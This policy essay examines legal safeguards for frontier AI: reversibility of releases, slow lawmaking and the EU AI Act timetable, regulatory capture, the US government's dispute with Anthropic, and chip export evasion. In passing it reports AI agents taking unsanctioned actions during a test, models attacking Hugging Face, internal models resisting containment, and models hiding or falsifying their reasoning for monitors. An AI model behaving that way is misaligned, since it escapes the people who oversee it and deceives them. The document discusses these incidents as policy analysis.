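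Whether a release can be reversed also affects whether safeguards fail together. When someone gets past the filter on a hosted model, the developer can still close the account and officials can still use their legal powers to order the model withdrawn. Publishing the weights is a single decision by the developer that removes its filter, its monitoring and its power to close accounts.

European law makes some allowance for developers that cannot recall a system after release. When people get round the safeguards against the newly banned images, the EU expects the developer to take corrective steps that are reasonable given how it released the system, including whether it was open source. It would not be sensible to require a recall that the developer cannot carry out, but the allowance may mean that a developer owes less correction because it made correction impossible. That is a reason to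 apply the stricter test before publication.

Switching a model off depends on somebody noticing the danger first, and it does not undo an attack that a user has already prepared or destroy a stolen copy. It can also hurt defenders, who lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks during the June withdrawal.

### Harm before release

Like a review before release, all these restrictions come too late to prevent harm from a model that is still being tested or used only inside the company. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in July 2026, during a test by the UK institute. The actions caused no known harm.

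The EU's AI Act mostly does not regulate models before release. Article 2(8), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Testing in real-world conditions is not exempt, but that term refers to planned trials outside a laboratory, so it probably does not cover a laboratory test whose agents unexpectedly reach the internet. A company's everyday use of its own model is a harder case. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes a company's own use, but only in the EU, and most leading developers do their work in the United States.

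In August Anthropic described an unreleased system, Model 2, which its staff used heavily for coding, generating data and tasks the model carries out on its own. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release it.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some people thought the companies should stop training new ones. Neither company denied the account in its reply. Anthropic answered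 that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Anthropic's answer is correct for one of the two main dangers, since keeping a model inside the company stops a terrorist from using it unless someone steals the weights. It does nothing about the other danger, a model that pursues its own goals, and may make that danger worse, because a model that writes the company's code and produces training data for its successors has more opportunity to do damage than one that answers customers' questions. Strict limits on release could add to the problem if developers respond by keeping their strongest models where those limits don't apply.

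The technical safeguards may be weakest in the same place. Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If such a model caused harm from inside the company, the victims could still sue, but no customer check or release review could have prevented the harm. Only the company's own staff could have stopped the model beforehand.

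## How slow legal safeguards are

Legal safeguards can also come too late. Friedman calls the gap between frontier AI and the state's capacity to oversee it the "pacing problem". Officials know less about the technology than developers do, and they must follow formal procedures before acting. By the time they understand a new ability and write a rule for it, the technology may have changed. For instance, a rule that required safety audits only for models above a certain size would miss smaller models once developers learned to give them the same dangerous abilities.

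Acting earlier is also difficult, as David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can change its course easily, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A faster agency would ease the pacing problem but not Collingridge's dilemma, because officials who act early still don't know what to forbid.

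### Measured times

Anthropic released its Fable 5.1 model on September 1, 2026, according to *科技巨头密集更新AI模型，“模型疲劳”问题凸显* (2026) on the Chinese news site IT之家. Fable 5.2 followed 69 days later, according to *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (Riley, 2026).

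The interval is much shorter if every flagship model counts. The two companies released 14 of them in the first 265 days of 2026, or one every 19 days, according to *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. In 2023 the interval was 73 days.

Many releases change little, however. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the programmer Willison (2026) counted only three real jumps in what language models and coding agents could do in the year to November 2026, or one every four months. Jumps are probably a better measure than releases for safety rules, since officials have to revise a rule only when abilities change. The pace may still quicken. According to 新智元, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research work that Claude could lead on its own rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August.

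It is harder to tell how long damages suits take. California sued OpenAI about four months after the company's models broke into Hugging Face, and that case has barely begun. In an older case, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, and a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994. The Supreme Court did not settle the amount until 2008, when it cut the award to about a tenth of that in *Exxon Shipping v. Baker*. Exxon could still pay, but Character.AI went bankrupt about two years after the first family sued it.

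| | Time | Example | Checks along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's next top model | 69 to 75 days | Fable 5.1 to 5.2, GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra | Mostly the developer's own tests |
| Emergency withdrawal | Hours | Commerce's letter to Anthropic, June 2026 | None outside the government |
| Identity review | Two days to two weeks (targets) | The two lower tiers of Anthropic's hacking program | Staff examine documents |
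| Pre-release review | 13 days of limited release; up to 30 days under the June order | GPT-5.6, June and July 2026 | Officials examine the model in private |
| Rulemaking | About 34 months, unfinished | US customer checks for cloud providers, proposed January 2024 | Public comments, final text, possible court challenge |
| Statute, from proposal to enforceable duties | 5 years and 3 months | EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Votes by parliament and governments, then a transition period |
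| Damages suit | 5 years to a verdict, 19 to the last major ruling | *Exxon Valdez* | Evidence, trial, appeals |

At Willison's rate of one jump in ability every four months, about eight jumps would occur in 34 months. But comparing statutes and rulemaking with an identity review is somewhat unfair to them, because the review only applies an existing rule, while a legislature has to write one. Most of the years are spent passing a licensing law and building an agency, which might then decide on each model in weeks.

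### Noticing, deciding and enforcing

Responding effectively to a danger takes time because somebody has to notice it, a government has to decide what to do, and officials have to make companies comply. Mark and Scher note that the US program to develop a coronavirus vaccine began two months after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis, the year after unemployment peaked at 10%. Both disasters were obvious by then, so the remaining delay was in deciding how to respond.

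Problems may be harder to notice with AI. OpenAI took nearly a week to realize that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, and a regulator that relies on the company's reports will usually find out later. Deciding how to respond can take longer than noticing, even when the problem is public. US officials took about a year to close a gap in their 2022 chip export rules, although the chips sold through it were publicly known.

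A government has to know which delay is longest before it can shorten the total by much. Suppose that noticing a danger takes a week, deciding what to do takes three years and enforcement takes another year. Noticing the danger instantly would save only a week out of just over four years. A law passed in advance that let officials act once they noticed the danger could save most of the three years, if the agency had the staff to use it.

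### The EU AI Act's timetable

The European Union's AI Act has suffered long delays in both deciding and enforcing. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the proposal had no specific duties for developers of general-purpose models. Lawmakers added those during the negotiations. The Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but its duties begin in stages. In July 2026 an amending law called the AI Omnibus changed some of the dates. The main ones are now as follows, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) and the law firm CMS (2026):

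- February 2, 2025: the first bans on harmful uses.
- August 2, 2025: duties for developers of general-purpose models.
- August 2, 2026: the Commission's power to enforce those duties, and most rules on labeling AI-generated content.
- December 2, 2026: the two new bans on AI-generated sexual material, and machine-readable marking by systems that were on sale before August 2026.
- August 2, 2027: duties for general-purpose models that were on sale before August 2025.
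- December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026): rules for stand-alone "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants.
- August 2, 2028 (originally August 2, 2027): rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices.
- August 2030: compliance by older high-risk systems meant for public authorities.
- December 31, 2030: compliance by AI in certain large EU computer systems.

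The last date falls almost ten years after the original proposal. The European Union said it postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed the change on November 19, 2025, and the change took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the postponed duties would have begun.

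Each month of postponement lets more high-risk systems avoid the rules even after they begin. If a company lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the rules begin, it can keep selling the same design without meeting them, unless it changes the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and can come under the rules without such a change.

The high-risk rules matter less for catastrophes than the duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) says these duties cover risks such as biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The Omnibus did not postpone these duties. But *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that for their first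 year, the Commission could not investigate developers, order them to correct anything or fine them. It still lacked these powers when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, shortly before that year ended.

The Commission's AI Office then moved fairly quickly. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after gaining its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September a Commission spokesman warned that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to an AFP report quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

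Using those powers will take longer. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers also argue that the Act doesn't cover accidents during testing because it exempts research, so the Office may have to win a dispute about its authority before it can act on such accidents.

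The Office is small for the job. Soares reported in July that it had 145 staff, including 34 on its compliance team and 38 on its safety team. The Commission wants to add 38 staff, but that depends on the 2027 budget. Under the Omnibus, when national authorities ask the Office to act on an AI system that it alone supervises, it has up to four months to say whether it intends to act. By Willison's count, that is long enough for another jump in AI ability.

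### What makes a fast tool fast

The June 2026 withdrawal took hours because it needed only a letter from the Commerce Department, which did not have to publish its reasons, invite comments or persuade a judge first. Commerce has taken nearly three years over customer checks for cloud providers, for which it followed the ordinary process of publishing a proposal and asking for comments. In November 2026, it restricted foreign companies' remote use of advanced chips through an interim final rule, which agencies can put into effect before they consider public comments.

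Procedure explains only part of the difference. The cloud proposal came from the previous administration, and the current one may not want it. Still, the tools in the table that work within days mostly let officials or a company act without outside approval, while those that take years mostly give other people a chance to object.

Those objections can catch mistakes. Before the June withdrawal, for example, somebody might have raised Anthropic's point that weaker models could find the same software flaws. A temporary emergency power with court review, like the one the Center for American Progress proposes, would let the government act quickly with some outside scrutiny. Mark and Scher expect that an agency approving models would also need flexible powers, because normal rulemaking may be too slow.

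A more radical idea is to have software apply the law. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) criticize courts for answering questions about AI agents slowly and after the event. They propose a public registry that links each agent to a legally responsible person or company. Software would check the agent's actions in real time against machine-readable contracts and laws, and could revoke the agent's authority. They acknowledge that agents outside the scheme are a limitation, and they have not yet tested the scheme in practice.

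Such a check would be fast because it would be a technical safeguard that applies legal rules. An agent able to escape the controls on a test might also escape this check, so the check would gain speed but lose some of the independence that makes a legal safeguard worth adding.

### Slowness as stability

Slow lawmaking also has a defense. If a government needs years to repeal a rule, a company's bad quarter or a rival's surprising new model is less likely to sweep the rule away. Suppose that in each quarter there is an independent 10% chance of enough political pressure to repeal a safety rule. If officials can repeal it within the quarter, the rule has about a 19% chance of surviving four years. If repeal takes four quarters of such pressure in a row, its chance of surviving is about 99.9%. (The figures are invented.)

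American experience fits this argument. President Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI on his first day in office, and the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models 18 days after imposing them. Neither could have happened so quickly if Congress had written the rules into a statute.

The European evidence is mixed. The AI Act took 39 months to get from proposal to entry into force, but the Omnibus took only eight months to get from proposal to postponing some of the Act's main duties. Changing a date is easier than writing a law, and the standards were late, so the postponement doesn't prove that lawmakers gave in to pressure. They kept the duties for general-purpose models and added two bans, but they weakened one duty that was already in force. Companies had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, and now they only have to take measures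 to support that understanding.

The calculation also depends on pressure coming and going at random, but competition between AI companies, or between the United States and China, can last for years. Under lasting pressure, a slow procedure only delays a rule's repeal by a year or two, and it delays corrections to badly written or outdated rules just as much. Slowness helps most when a sound rule already applies and the pressure against it is brief. A rule that has not yet taken effect protects nobody, and lawmakers can postpone it before companies have spent much on complying.

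## Capture and political control of regulators

The fastest legal safeguards leave decisions to a few officials, so it matters who influences those officials. Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler thought this was the normal outcome. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he argued that industries seek regulation because it can keep out competitors. One of his examples was the US airline regulator, which had not approved any new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

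Voters rarely stop regulatory capture, because a few companies get the benefit and everyone else shares the cost. If a rule costs 300 million people $1 each and earns ten companies $30 million each, those companies can each afford a team of lobbyists, while nobody else has much reason to read the rule.

### Routes of influence

Later scholars widened the idea to include rules that are too weak. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, counted a policy as captured only if it both harms the public interest and results from industry influence, so a good rule that companies lobbied for doesn't qualify.

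Some of this influence depends on money and jobs. Companies pay lobbyists and donate to campaigns. They also hire former officials, which gives current officials a reason to stay on good terms with a possible employer. Two experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who joined the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from parts of the EU's AI Act.

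Companies also know more about their models than regulators do, and can exploit this by choosing what to disclose. A former congressional staffer compared arguing with them over technical details to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Officials may also come to share the industry's outlook, for instance because they admire its executives.

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. Most were in the United States, and none worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a list of routes by which industry influences policy and asked which mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting, which means steering which issues and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews. An example is the claim that regulation would make the United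 States lose an AI race with China. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in ten, and donations and gifts in four.

Most interviewees feared weak rules or none at all, and only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors. Most did not think US policy had been captured yet. The sample was small and not random, so these counts reflect what experts worried about, not how often each route to capture succeeds. One interviewee doubted that companies wanted barriers to entry, arguing that AI developers had not yet turned their models into successful products. That argument is now dated, since investors value OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each.

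Researchers have since examined one possible route to capture, the evidence companies submit in public comments to agencies. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analyzed 2,664 comments on 40 US proposals and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses cited less evidence than others did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The researchers found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry control what regulators know. But companies can also withhold information or make their case privately, and public comments may not reveal either.

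Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched more broadly in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* and found 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. Most were attempts to frame public debate, break laws or interpret laws in contentious ways. The count depends on what journalists chose to report, and the researchers do not present it as a measure of how much capture occurs. Their definition of capture is also very broad, since a company can break copyright law without controlling any regulator.

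### Weak rules and closed markets

A captured regulator can weaken a safety rule for the whole industry or use the rule to protect established companies from new rivals. Identifying each kind of capture requires different evidence.

| | Capture that weakens rules | Capture that keeps rivals out |
|---|---|---|
| What companies ask for | Exemptions, higher thresholds, delays | Costly duties that they already meet |
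| Who gains | Every developer the rule would have covered | Large, established developers |
| Signs in the rule | Officials drop a protection without a good reason | A duty burdens small developers and adds little safety |
| Signs afterward | The regulator almost never refuses or fines anyone | Few new developers enter the market |
| Innocent explanation | The protection did not work or was not ready | The danger really does require expensive precautions |

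None of these signs proves capture. Tran and colleagues cite political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a rule may match a group's wishes even if the group has not captured anyone. The European Union's postponement of its rules for high-risk AI is an example. Birhane and colleagues say the European Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to simplify the AI Act, but the technical standards were also late. To show capture, a critic would need evidence that the Commission would have kept its original dates if companies had not lobbied.

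Companies' public positions suggest that they mostly want weaker rules. *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* describes companies lobbying largely against regulation and for a federal law that would override state AI laws. Ball points out that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. He worries more that groups whose work AI threatens, such as teachers, doctors and lawyers, might try to influence a central AI regulator. But a company can benefit from a barrier without openly asking for one. The former staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors bear the same cost.

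Companies can also use the fear of capture to argue against all regulation, a tactic that an online essay calls *Reverse regulatory capture*. Their warning may be correct even when it is self-serving. But capture can also produce weak rules, so having no regulator does not reliably protect against it.

### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

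Campaign spending is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies and their leaders gave over $180 million to political groups before the November midterm elections. Some of it went to groups that do not disclose their donors, and some to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats.

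The money comes from two opposing networks. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on condition that none of the money went to elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million.

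The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the defeat is weak evidence that voters opposed regulation.

Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election and spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent in a competitive race was $4.8 million for a Republican in South Carolina, who lost. White (2026) calculated in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together spent $250 million, and that most of their money in races it could have affected went to losing candidates. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in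 politics was clearly not working.

These results make it hard to argue that the industry has bought Congress. The two networks want different laws, and money could not overcome the public's dislike of AI data centers, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But a super PAC can influence a legislator without winning an election. White argues that much of the crypto groups' power came from lawmakers' fear of them, which the groups' losses have now reduced. A legislator who saw Leading the Future spend $8.1 million against Bores might still decide not to sponsor a similar law. That influence would be hard to measure, because its only visible result is that a bill is not introduced.

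Anthropic's support for regulation doesn't by itself show public spirit or a wish to shut out rivals. That support would look more like an attempt to shut out rivals if the company wanted requirements that cost small developers a lot and added little safety.

### Who saw the American framework

In August 2026 the White House showed its unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models to a select group of technology companies. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and another group led a letter in which more than two dozen organizations, including the consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative Americans for Prosperity, asked the president to publish the framework. The signatories accepted that some parts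 might have to stay secret, but warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench those companies' models.

The president's June order gave those companies a chance to shape the rules. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order told agencies to design the framework "with AI developers" and mentioned no other group. The order also promised "trusted partners" early access to new models without defining who could become one. The essay argues that leading developers could use such an arrangement to control the market and keep out competitors. Officials also reportedly cut the planned review from 90 days to 30 to win over a skeptical industry, which may be a sign of weaker rules.

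One possible, fairly innocent explanation for the selective preview is that officials consulted the companies the framework would affect, since it reportedly covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities. Review also burdens large developers, as it did when it delayed GPT-5.6. But a smaller company can't tell whether its next model will be covered or how to become a trusted partner.

The large companies therefore gained an advantage, but the public evidence does not show that they asked officials to exclude anyone. Earlier drafts and meeting records might show whether they did. The nonprofit Protect Democracy has sued to enforce a request for information about the framework and its legal basis.

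### The government's dispute with Anthropic

Officials can also misuse a safety power for their own ends, even if no company has captured them. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the Democrats. Nobody has shown that this happened. Critics who fear political abuse point mainly to the government's dispute with Anthropic.

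The US military began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's terms barred their use for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, and the company refused to relax those terms. On February 27 and March 3, 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. They also ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). They banned defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

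Those measures went much further than ending a contract. The Defense Department invoked a rarely used security law instead of ordinary purchasing procedures, according to Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation. The California court called the government's record of its reasons "slim" and set the designation aside on August 27. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) replied for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, that the military cannot rely on an essential supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses.

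The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled for the government in a parallel case on September 25. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, two of the three judges found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that Claude posed a security risk. Restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that the department had acted because of the contract terms, not Anthropic's support for AI regulation. The third judge dissented. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to Krumins (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

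The security argument is serious, because an army needs to know that its software will work during an operation. That justifies buying from another company, but it is a weaker reason to forbid a contractor to use Claude for unrelated work. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the judges at a hearing in May also stressed how unpredictable AI models are. But other companies' models are unpredictable too, so this doesn't explain why the department singled out Anthropic.

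After Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were withdrawn in June, Transformer wrote that the government's already fraught relationship with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether officials feared the models or wanted to crush a company they disliked. It also called the government's decision arbitrary because officials had applied no agreed test or threshold. Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find similar flaws, yet the directive covered only Anthropic's models.

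However, an official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. A small bypass in a model that is very good at hacking may mean that worse ones exist. The Center for American Progress, though very critical of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Officials later asked OpenAI to limit its next model and lifted the controls on Anthropic after it improved its filter, and both decisions also fit a security motive.

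The security concern was probably real, but officials could have had a grudge as well. Outsiders could tell the two apart only by checking whether the government treats similar flaws the same way regardless of who made the model, and they cannot do that while the standard is secret.

### How control changes the way a license fails

When licensing is under political control, approval depends on who the developer is, so regulators approve a dangerous model from a favored company and reject a safe one from a disfavored company. Political control can also weaken technical safeguards, because a developer that expects officials to use a reported flaw against it has reason to report less. Courts may offer only limited help, since the appeals court's majority held that the president and the defense secretary must decide how to balance the security risks.

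If established companies use licensing to keep rivals out, the review may still work well, and the remaining developers might be under less pressure to race. But the public then depends on fewer companies, so a mistake at one of them affects more people. Officials may also hesitate to refuse a model from a company whose products the government needs.

Regulatory capture that weakens rules does the most to make legal and technical safeguards fail together. A regulator that accepts whatever a developer believes about its own model will miss the same flaws the developer missed. Regulators in nuclear power, oil and finance have similarly deferred to the companies they oversee.

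A captured license can even be worse than none, because other people may rely on it. Suppose that without a license, insurers, customers and independent researchers would catch half of all dangerous flaws. Once a license exists, they relax and catch only 20%. If the official review independently catches a share d of the flaws, the share that everyone misses is

(1 − d) × 0.8.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 50% of flaws go undetected without a license, and that with a license 80% are still undetected when the review begins. A sound review that catches 60% of those leaves 32% of all flaws undetected, while a captured review that catches 5% leaves 76%. With these figures, the license makes people safer only if the review catches more than 37.5% of the remaining flaws.

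Most of the extra danger comes from misplaced trust. If outsiders knew that the review caught only 5% of the flaws, they would keep checking as carefully as before, and 47.5% would go undetected, slightly fewer than with no license. Regulators can therefore limit the damage from their own capture by publishing what they tested and found, even if they must withhold the test questions.

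## Evasion across borders and through open-weight models

Even a regulator that no company has captured has little power outside its own country. People can get around a national rule by moving the activity to a country where the rule doesn't apply, using an intermediary abroad, or switching to a product the rule doesn't cover.

Chinese AI companies have used all three routes to obtain computing power despite US controls on advanced chips. The OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* (2025) describes engineers who carried hard drives of training data to Malaysia and trained models there on rented Nvidia chips. Other companies allegedly bought chips through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. Many also switched to the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the controls. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion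 worth of H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025. Those H20s had as much computing power as about 220,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

Renting chips abroad was generally legal when the engineers went to Malaysia, and so was buying the H20 before April 2025. Better enforcement would not have stopped either practice, so officials had to write new rules.

### The gap for overseas subsidiaries

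Since November 2023 the United States has required a license to export advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the buyer operates. Without this rule, a Chinese company could order the chips through a subsidiary in Malaysia.

Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, a law firm's analysis, explains why it became unclear whether this requirement still applied. In January 2025 the Commerce Department moved part of it into a new section of the regulations, along with the AI Diffusion Rule, which set license requirements for chip exports worldwide. That May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new rule's requirements. It had still not formally repealed the rule in February 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). Exporters had to work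 out whether the older requirement had lapsed too.

Commerce answered them a year later, on May 31, 2026. Its export-control bureau, BIS, stated in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the 2023 requirement had applied all along. But NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* (2026) described a potential loophole that the department itself had created.

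Nobody has published a count of the chips that went through the gap. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites an estimate of hundreds of thousands, which one anonymous source in the chip supply chain gave to Reuters. Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it because the Commerce Department had already sent it a letter with the same requirement. If Nvidia obeyed the letter, the chips probably reached the subsidiaries through other sellers, such as companies that build servers.

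The correction did not stop the use of chips already delivered, since the bureau let legitimate data centers keep using them until further notice. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, said another gap remained because chip factories such as Taiwan's TSMC no longer had to make extra checks that the advanced chips they produced were not for Chinese shell companies.

US officials opened the gap by suspending one rule without explaining what happened to another, and took a year to say so. Chinese companies did not need to trick anyone to benefit from it.

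### Smuggled chips

Smugglers use an intermediary to hide the real buyer. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged a cofounder of the server maker Supermicro with routing $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, adds that the buyer was reportedly a firm in Bangkok, and that its servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total. The Commerce Department's list of warning signs includes a buyer that cannot show it has enough power to run the chips, so a careful seller could have checked for this.

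Epoch AI has made the most detailed public estimate of total chip smuggling, using two methods. In the first, it collected allegations from indictments and news reports, reduced the figures to allow for false or exaggerated claims, and scaled them up to account for undetected smuggling. In the second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's gray market by their likely sales. Journalists can find these sellers fairly easily because selling the chips is legal inside China.

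The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, and the second about 700,000. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. If investigators had traced 100,000 smuggled chips, the true total would be 1 million at the lower rate and 125,000 at the higher one.

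The think tank CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, close to Epoch's estimate of 169,000. The two estimates only partly corroborate each other, because Epoch borrowed part of CNAS's method. Trade records are more independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

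Grunewald estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. US export controls still seem to have some effect. By Epoch's count, about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Epoch also expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and says US export controls are a major limit on Huawei's growth. Export controls can slow a country down even when some chips get past them, but they don't give anyone confidence that a particular developer lacks chips.

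Allowing more sales has not yet moved much of the trade into legal channels. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the January 2026 rule on Nvidia's H200 could permit exports of up to a million chips. Grunewald thinks only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November.

### Nvidia's testimony

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had long denied that anyone was smuggling the company's most advanced chips into China. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had never publicly acknowledged the smuggling before.

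Huang blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell the servers to data centers and cloud providers. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them to China, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling."

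Senators asked him repeatedly about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. By November 2025 Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia audited the company and found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

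One seller's refusal achieves little if the customer can buy the same product from someone else. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang testified that during inspections his staff got the impression that the company did not want them to look inside some boxes, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. This customer check worked, at least in that someone noticed a warning sign and acted on it. But according to Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026), Megaspeed imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips after the cutoff. It presumably bought them through other suppliers.

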